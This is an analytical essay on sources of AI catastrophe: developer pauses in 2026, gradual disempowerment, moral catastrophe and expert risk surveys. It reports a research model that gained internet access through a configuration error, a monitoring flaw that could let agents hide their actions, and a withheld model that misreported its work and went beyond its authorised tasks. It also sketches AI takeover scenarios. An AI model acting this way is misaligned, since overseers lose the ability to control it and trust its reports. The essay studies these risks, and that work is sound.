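Regulation can also prevent what looks like a technical accident, by giving researchers time to discover a flaw before release. Calling a catastrophe a technical accident is therefore a poor guide to how to prevent it. The remedy depends more on whether developers lack a solution or have one they won't use. If they lack one, alignment research is essential. If they won't use the one they have, research helps mainly by making it easier to adopt, and rules that bind every competitor may do more.

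The company still bears some of the blame. "Our rival would have done it anyway" is an excuse only if it's true, and the rival may be rushing because it believes the same about the company. But if the rival really would have done it, replacing the company's managers with more careful people might not make the world much safer. The failure is then shared by the company and everyone who could have changed the rules of the race, including its rivals and governments.

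### What did developers do in 2026?

Developers held back several times in 2026, but competition limited what they were willing to promise. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the public-information version of the model, in which the leader can take precautions only if it is well ahead.

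Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed this to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, but with restrictions on its use for hacking.

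Later in September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research reported that month that an earlier review had found more weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

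During that second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest case of known misbehaviour stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

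This counts against the idea that competition always forces a release. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The company also had other products to sell. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, it had added two models to the GPT-6 range the week before and promised more soon. The decision also may not be final, since Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI described the release as delayed. It isn't clear what has happened to the model since.

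Keeping a model from the public doesn't make it safe. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an extremely high bar for those it releases to users.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards, and that governments later seek agreement with authoritarian states.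 Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

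In the model's terms, the company heads offered to reduce enmity among themselves while enmity between their countries stayed high. Amodei shares some of the worry about foreign rivals. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

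Some of the companies' own staff doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some feared that executives would put profits first. These fears don't show that executives have done so. But the public record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are, because companies announce their pauses and have good reason to keep quiet about releases made against internal advice.

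On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

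Critics doubt that this means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and notes that the company released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article also mentions what may be better evidence of restraint, which is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei says the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

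Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has a different objection. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that a company must also build very powerful AI to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to build it faster. There is some sign that when one company delays, the others continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a neutral source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

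Amodei now wants Congress to slow everyone down by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he argues that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

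Until such rules exist, the best evidence will come from decisions that cause a developer to fall behind its rivals. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. If Anthropic kept waiting while a rival overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence that known danger can stop a developer than a pause of 11 days or six weeks.

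## Can a catastrophe nobody wants occur when every AI does what its user asks?

If a company knowingly releases a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe, that is still consistent with the claim that AI serving no one's intentions is the main source of AI catastrophe. A catastrophe that nobody wanted, even though every AI did what its user wanted, would be harder to reconcile with the claim.

AIs that do what their users ask can still produce a bad outcome that nobody wants. In an invented example, a hundred companies each employ human managers and could replace them with AI. A company that does so saves $3 million a year, but its former managers then spend less, which costs each of the hundred companies $50,000 a year. Whatever the others do, a company gains $2.95 million a year by automating, and its AI correctly tells the owner so. Once all of them have automated, each saves $3 million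 a year but loses $5 million, so every owner is worse off, although no AI has pursued an aim of its own.

So an outcome that nobody wanted doesn't imply that an AI was misaligned. But a loss of $2 million is not a catastrophe, and showing that humanity could lose its future in a similar way requires a much longer argument.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a catastrophe is possible. As AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, humans could slowly lose influence, and the loss could become permanent without any AI plotting to take over.

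They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century.

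Governments need their citizens too, and states funded by oil suggest what happens when they need them less. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them, but AI could keep such ideas alive and spread them. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and those posts became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

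Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones. AI might eventually do nearly every task. Companies that kept people in charge would then lose business to faster rivals. Employers and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to acquire, which would make people even less useful.

### How one loss leads to another

Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they depend on the government for nearly everything, and the government no longer needs their work. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

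In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss if people can never again direct the economy towards what they want. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain influence, so depending heavily on AI isn't enough.

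Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or state "misaligned" when it stops giving people what they want. This differs from AI misalignment because it can happen while each AI follows its user's instructions. If we counted it as an AI alignment failure anyway, the claim that misaligned AI is the main source of AI catastrophe would again be true by definition.

### What could happen after alignment succeeds?

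David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours how this might continue once people could trust AI to follow their goals.

Economists often object that people would still find work, because even someone worse than AI at everything is less bad at some things than at others. Duvenaud replies that hiring people might not be worth the trouble. Employers don't want 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and it might seem irresponsible for a hospital with excellent AI surgeons to let a person operate.

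Duvenaud expects life to be good at first, with cheap goods and much better services. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. An acre that supports one family might instead be used to run millions of digital minds, and the family's claim to it might come to look selfish. He points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are larger than they need.

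People would presumably own the AI companies, so they could live on the profits. Duvenaud doubts that this protection would last. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is imperfect because other people owned the new factories, whereas the people at risk from AI would own it. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why the owners wouldn't keep a small share of the income forever.

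He also thinks it would be unstable to deny property and legal rights forever to the most productive beings in the economy. But an AI that only wanted to serve its owner would have no reason to demand property for itself. This part of his account depends on AIs having their own goals, which somebody might give them on purpose or by accident, so it is weaker evidence that disempowerment would follow if every AI remained intent-aligned.

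### Critch's automated companies

Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually, companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

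These companies give their human staff generous retirement packages and sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Regulators can't keep up with them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

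In one of Critch's variations on the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business. The ending stays the same because competition keeps eliminating whoever is slower. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI might achieve little, since others would take over its role.

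### Christiano's reply

In the discussion of Critch's story, Paul Christiano asked why the companies' owners end up with nothing. An AI trying to benefit shareholders could automate, trade and invest as fast as its rivals, and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked. If oxygen was running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other systems worked to secure electricity. It would also explain to the company's board where things were heading. Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while understanding that its actions will kill them.

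The story's wording supports him. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that earlier training tuned for productive business practices. These seem unlikely to be the objectives the owners wanted.

Critch answered that the AI running a company might start out well aligned. At first, the board meets with it regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to operate without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes they would all stop, but they never reach an agreement.

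This version puts much more of the blame on the owners. But it would be a clear counterexample to the claim only if the AI remained willing to stop or return the company's resources whenever the owners asked, and they kept choosing not to ask. Rohin Shah thought that failures of alignment and coordination each made the story more plausible, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. The story is therefore weak evidence that competition would cause extinction if alignment worked well.

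### Would owners act on a warning?

In the example of the hundred companies, each AI could also tell its owner that all the owners would benefit from agreeing to keep their managers. However, a company that broke the agreement would still gain $2.95 million. The AIs could draft the contract and look for cheating, but somebody would have to impose a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

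Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the model of an AI race, expected governments to do this. A few of them control much of the world economy, and they have regulated companies over dangers much smaller than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that the leaders, too, were going to die.

This reply is strong against Critch's ending but weaker against relative disempowerment, in which leaders might live comfortably for decades. Critch also worried that each step could be too small to prompt leaders to meet and negotiate. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that advice from aligned AI was the biggest reason for hope, but that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also keep unrestricted AI for themselves and give everyone else versions that won't help organise effective protests.

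A user may also come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer judge its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes from a model that even a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops questioning it. Tests before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but they don't limit the influence the system gains later. An aligned adviser might use that influence well, but the user would find it harder to notice if it didn't.

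Some warnings may never come if nobody checks the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition gives companies a reason to use unverified AI, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk of catastrophe. Having a second AI check the work can create false confidence, since both systems may share blind spots. One remedy the paper suggests is to use AI-driven practice to rebuild the human expertise that automation erodes.

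### Does competition leave room for human needs?

Even owners who heeded a warning might worry that spending money on human needs would put them out of business. Christiano thinks this cost is tiny compared with the resources of a fast-growing economy. A simple formula shows why he might be right. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owners reinvest, then:

$$\frac{\text{final share of the economy}}{\text{initial share}} = G^{\,s/S-1}$$

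Here *G* is how many times larger the economy becomes, *s* is the share of income one group reinvests, and *S* is the share everyone else reinvests. The table assumes the group starts small, everyone else reinvests 99%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold.

| Income the group reinvests | Portion of its initial share that it keeps | Growth in its wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
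| 80% | 17% | about 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | about 105-fold |

In a rougher estimate for the 95% case, Christiano thought the group would lose about half of its share. By either estimate, people could spend 5% of an enormous income on themselves and remain influential. A group that spent half would lose 99% of its share but still become 105 times richer, so it would lose relative power without becoming poor.

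But wealth protects people only if they can buy what they need. If the price of farmland rose 1,000-fold, a 105-fold increase in wealth wouldn't keep up. The calculation also assumes that nobody takes the group's property, and it doesn't apply to people who have only their wages.

Some economic models are more pessimistic. In an example from *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), a person gets a better immediate deal from an AI than from another person. But the AI spends everything it earns on its own services, so the money never returns to people. The two people can avoid this trap by buying only from each other. That would be harder among millions of strangers, because someone who bought from a neighbour might never get the money back. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) goes further and finds that AI agents more powerful than people would bring people no economic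 benefit in any equilibrium.

In both models, AI is an economic agent in its own right, whereas Christiano's aligned AI would pass its earnings to its owner. The models show why ownership matters but don't show that people would lose it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models AI agents that can form organisations without people, much as in Critch's story. It stresses that its scenarios follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

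### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would organise and fight back. They might do so long before AI could replace them, because people act on what they expect. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to, and fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval in the same way.

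This is a good criticism of any confident forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain how it might fail, and they don't estimate how strong it would be. But conflict could make things worse, for instance by pushing rival states to automate their armies faster. Jedlička concludes that the future could branch or reverse in many more ways, not that people would stay in control.

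*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, answers the worry by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, argues that elections could continue but decide less and less as politicians come to rely on AI for advice, legislation and enforcement.

Early signs of disempowerment might appear among people who work with AI, before it replaces them. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, expects workers to compete first with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects different values than work people do alone, human influence could shrink while people still have jobs. The study treats the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and pervasive than what it examines in individual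 users, so evidence about those users can't show how likely that outcome is.

The outcome depends heavily on when people act. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and that AI could help them coordinate while reducing their influence. People would have more power to bargain for lasting protections while governments and companies still needed them than after AI did nearly all the work, when they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled it.

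## Would AI that serves people faithfully carry out moral catastrophes?

Even if people stay in control and AI does what they want, they could want something terrible. Many slave-owners were proud of their way of life, and an AI aligned with their intentions would have helped them run their plantations.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as a serious wrong, closer to death or slavery than to an insult, that has a great many victims and for which responsibility is widespread. Responsibility for slavery, for example, extended to people who only bought what slaves produced.

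### Why we may be doing something terrible

Williams first argues that almost every other society has done something terrible, such as oppressing people for their race, sex or religion, starting needless wars, or routinely torturing prisoners. Many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it would be naive to assume that his generation is also the first without serious blind spots.

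A moral relativist could reply that there is no moral truth for a society to get wrong. Williams finds this unbelievable, because it would mean that a sincere Nazi was not mistaken in any sense. But Williams's worry doesn't depend entirely on objective moral truth. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Introducing Better Futures* that people who reject objective moral truth can still fear that the future will go against the values they would hold after careful reflection.

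Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. We could be mistaken about which beings matter, how harshly to punish criminals, how much we owe the poor, or what we owe future generations. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that we aren't committing a moral catastrophe. The chance that we are right about all of them is:

$$0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$$

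That leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. The table shows how the result depends on the two numbers.

| Confidence on each issue | Number of issues | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15 | 14% |
| 95% | 15 | 54% |
| 90% | 15 | 79% |
| 95% | 30 | 79% |

Williams considers his figures conservative. He expects a full list to have far more than 15 entries, some of them much more likely than 5%.

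The issues may not be independent, though. If we were bound to be either right about all 15 or wrong about all 15, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5%. If no two of the mistakes could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams points out that some exclude each other, since we can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Others probably go together, because someone who cares too little about suffering may be wrong about farms, prisons and poverty at once. So 54% is only an illustration, but unless the mistakes overlap almost completely, the chance that we are wrong about at least one issue is well above the chance for any single issue.

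### What would obedient AI scale up?

Farming is the clearest case of a possible wrong that technology has already multiplied. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. Over 70 billion land animals are now slaughtered in them each year, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the long-term future. Two Forethought researchers think the suffering on farms may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries (Moorhouse and MacAskill, *No Easy Eutopia*, 2025).

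Someone who gives animals much less weight could still find the numbers alarming. Williams points out that Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year.

Suppose a company asks an obedient AI to make chicken a third cheaper. The AI might find ways to raise more birds in less space, and customers would probably buy more meat. If another company asked it to develop meat that didn't come from animals, it would work just as hard on that. So the result depends on what people ask for and can pay for.

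Digital minds could make such catastrophes much larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if conscious beings can exist as software, they could vastly outnumber biological ones. If people owned these digital beings like any other program, the beings might have far worse lives than they could have had, even without suffering, and switching them off might amount to killing them.

But giving digital minds too many rights could also be a disaster. If they could vote and multiplied faster than people, they would soon outvote everyone else. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively valuable might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

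The obedient AI might itself be the victim, which is especially awkward for people who want to solve alignment first. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, and if such an AI is conscious, its developers would have done wrong by succeeding at alignment.

Victims have often helped to end moral catastrophes by protesting, going on strike and persuading others. Forethought points out that chickens can't do this, and that developers could design digital minds never to complain. An obedient AI wouldn't complain on their behalf either, unless its principal wanted it to.

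A moral catastrophe is not always an existential one. Factory farming has not destroyed humanity's potential, because people could still abolish it. It would threaten that potential if it became permanent, or if people spread something like it across most of the future.

### How much value could we lose without a disaster?

MacAskill's essays on "better futures" try to measure what is at stake. The model behind them, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out, multiplies two numbers:

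$$V = S \times F$$

Here *S* is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. *F* is how good we should expect the future to be if it does, as a fraction of the best future we could realistically reach. *V* is the expected value of the future.

MacAskill illustrates this with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, which makes *V* 0.08. If survival were certain, *V* would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If *S* stayed at 80% but the future were as good as possible, *V* would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* to just 12.5% would increase *V* as much as making survival certain.

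| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's numbers, and his arithmetic is right. The last row shows the opposite result, for someone who expects survival to lead to a nearly ideal future. There is more to gain from flourishing than from survival whenever *F* is smaller than *S*.

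By MacAskill's figures, misaligned AI could account for at most 0.02 of the possible loss, even if it were the only threat to survival. But AI that served bad values would not necessarily cause all of the remaining 0.72, because people could also waste the future without AI's help.

The result also depends heavily on what it means for a future to be worth 10%. MacAskill defines it as a future exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Such a future could still be a wonderful place to live. He and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy people live as they like, nature thrives and animals hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), they admit that their intuitions strongly favour this utopia over the gamble, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

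Someone who trusts those intuitions can reject the 36-fold difference. If they would take the gamble only if it offered at least an 80% chance of the best future, they value the common-sense utopia 80% as highly as the best future. If they also expected survival to bring such a utopia, then at MacAskill's 80% chance of survival they would have as much to gain from survival as from flourishing.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned readers against thinking of a low-scoring future as barren, because the joy and freedom in it would be entirely real. This makes it odd to call such a future a catastrophe, although a permanent loss of 90% of humanity's potential meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The argument for flourishing is much stronger against the claim that misalignment puts the most value at risk than against the claim that it would cause the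 most terrible events.

### Can a single flaw ruin the future?

MacAskill now puts *F* at 5% to 10%, up from below 1%. His figures are low partly because he and Moorhouse think a single moral flaw could eliminate most of the future's value. A civilisation might be rich and free but have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. For example, it might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships and never learn anything. That could be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but it might be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

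They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If four factors score 1 and a fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. They compare such a future to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. If each of the five factors is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

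If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the future with one bad score would keep 82% of its value. Multiplying them is an assumption, which the comparison with depression makes plausible but does not prove.

Carl Shulman accepted the model for the sake of argument but drew a different conclusion. If the future depends on getting many things right, fixing one of them won't help much, because people will still get the others wrong. With ten factors that each score 0.5, the future is worth about 0.001, and perfecting one factor adds only another 0.001. But if wealth and better reasoning would lead people to a nearly ideal future anyway, preventing a 1% risk of permanent tyranny would add about 0.01, ten times as much. Shulman therefore saw more value in protecting a future that was already likely to go well, including from a takeover by AI.

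MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. If there are five factors and each scores 0.5, perfecting one would add about 0.03, which is more than preventing the tyranny would add. People might also be able to improve several factors at once.

Another objection is that value might have a ceiling, in which case a very good but far from perfect future might already be close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill think few plausible views work this way. If good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, then on one natural model a future that used one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bad things would achieve less than half of its possible value. If good things can cancel out bad ones, a wide range of futures might count as nearly ideal, but a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

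A reader, Oscar D, suggested avoiding this problem by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill agreed that this would work, but thought the resulting view would probably favour human extinction in the near future.

People with different values might also divide the reachable galaxies between them. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia, they could build it in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies, about 20 billion, to people who wanted as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

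Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone. If each side values getting its way completely at 100 and has an even chance of doing so, its expected value is 50. A compromise that removed only the suffering that deep ecologists would least mind losing might guarantee each side 60.

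Trade makes it less important for everyone to agree on the right values, but it only works if several groups have power. Chickens have nothing to trade, so someone has to care enough about them to bargain on their behalf.

### Would people come to want better things?

Matthew Barnett's point about selfish spending suggests that AI could be perfectly aligned with people who do nothing good with it.

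Forethought considers one reason to be more hopeful, which is that people might give away a larger share of their money as they grow richer. Each extra luxury adds less to a rich person's life than the one before, while each extra gift to charity can help someone new. But existing billionaires offer little support for this. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes may also have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or own more galaxies than a rival.

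People might want better things after careful reflection. Wei Dai doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same answer. He thinks agreement would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. He also sees morality as largely a contest for status. Few people will admit to holding a moral view because it impresses others, so this source of error is hard to discuss, let alone correct. Dai also fears that helpful AI could corrupt its users' values.

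Forethought shares his doubt that people would agree after reflection, which it compares to a long walk. People who set out from the same place are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart after 100 miles. If there is no objective moral truth, it's hard to see what would bring people's views back together. If there is one, it may strike most people as so strange that they refuse to act on it.

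### The case for waiting

None of this shows that we should try to answer the moral questions before building obedient AI. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, someone working on alignment argued that, whatever the answers turn out to be, the work now is to solve alignment and make sure that well-intentioned people control the result. Humanity could then take its time over the moral questions, in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "long reflection".

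Obedient AI would have advantages in such a period. People could change its instructions when they changed their minds, which might be impossible with an AI that protected the values of 2026. It could also help them resolve factual disputes and correct errors in reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement. Nick Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, suggesting that the human brain may be poorly suited to philosophy. If he is right, people who wait could have much better help than anyone has now.

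Williams's own advice partly supports waiting. Since we don't know which of our practices is the catastrophe, he recommends faster intellectual progress and a more flexible society, so that people can discover the wrong and stop it quickly. MacAskill also thinks that committing to one vision of the ideal future now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

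But Williams compares the urgency of this preparation to that of ending slavery or stopping the Holocaust, and thinks it could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war.

Waiting also allows deaths that a later generation couldn't undo, even if it ended factory farming. If factory farming kept killing 70 billion animals a year through 20 years of reflection, 1.4 trillion would die.

### Choices that may not wait

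The defence of waiting assumes that people will still be able to correct their mistakes. A ruler who seized power could prevent this, but so could an elected legislature. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, hoping to stop slave states from seceding. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, and blocked any later amendment on the matter. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong about slavery.

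People could eventually have defied such an amendment. They might find it much harder to defy an AI that faithfully enforced the amendment, if its original principals had told it to ignore anyone who tried to change it. So obedient AI keeps the choice open only if the people who first control it want that.

Some choices could be irreversible even if nobody meant them to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could speed up industry so much that people begin settling space on a large scale within years or decades. The first settlers could claim almost all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. If governments let them, a few people might own most of the universe. Dividing it equally among everyone alive could leave much of it with people who would waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would see any large settlement as a catastrophe, while others would see leaving the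 stars empty as a terrible waste. Doing nothing would favour whoever gets there first.

The hardest problem for the defence is that people may not want to reflect on their values. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask those advisers how to carry out their plans rather than whether their values are wrong. In Forethought's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of moral reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers instead, but most people would still buy the present. An obedient AI would help such people get what they already wanted. Even Rohin Shah doubted that it would raise moral questions they saw no need to ask.

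Developers could train AI to raise those questions anyway. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as accepting correction. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* wanted to pause AI development now, partly to work out how to build AI that gives competent, critical moral advice instead of uncritically doing what people seem to want. The reply was that a pause two years later might do ten times as much good, because AI would be able to help with the work by then.

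Moorhouse thinks such advisers would be difficult to train, because developers can most easily teach a skill when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers to train on, and people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might therefore learn to use the language of moral philosophy to tell people what they want to hear. If so, better AI would not necessarily give better moral advice, and waiting for that advice would be riskier than it seems.

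It may be possible to postpone the answers without letting early decisions settle them. Williams recommends that laws expire automatically unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. Governments could apply this to claims in space, so that ownership of a star system lapsed after 50 years unless a later generation confirmed it. They would have to agree on the rule before the first settlers left and ensure that the settlers' AI would obey it.

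## How do experts divide the risk among these sources?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can count how many came from misaligned AI, from conspirators or from AI that faithfully served bad values. Some researchers have instead asked experts to estimate the shares. The experts' estimates put misaligned AI among the leading dangers, but they don't settle whether it accounts for more than half of the total risk.

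### Five ways to lose the future

The most direct evidence is a 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

In three of the scenarios, misaligned AI takes control of the future. One system might quickly become powerful enough to dominate the world, many influence-seeking systems might take over together, or AI might gradually steer society towards goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. The other two are war and deliberate misuse.

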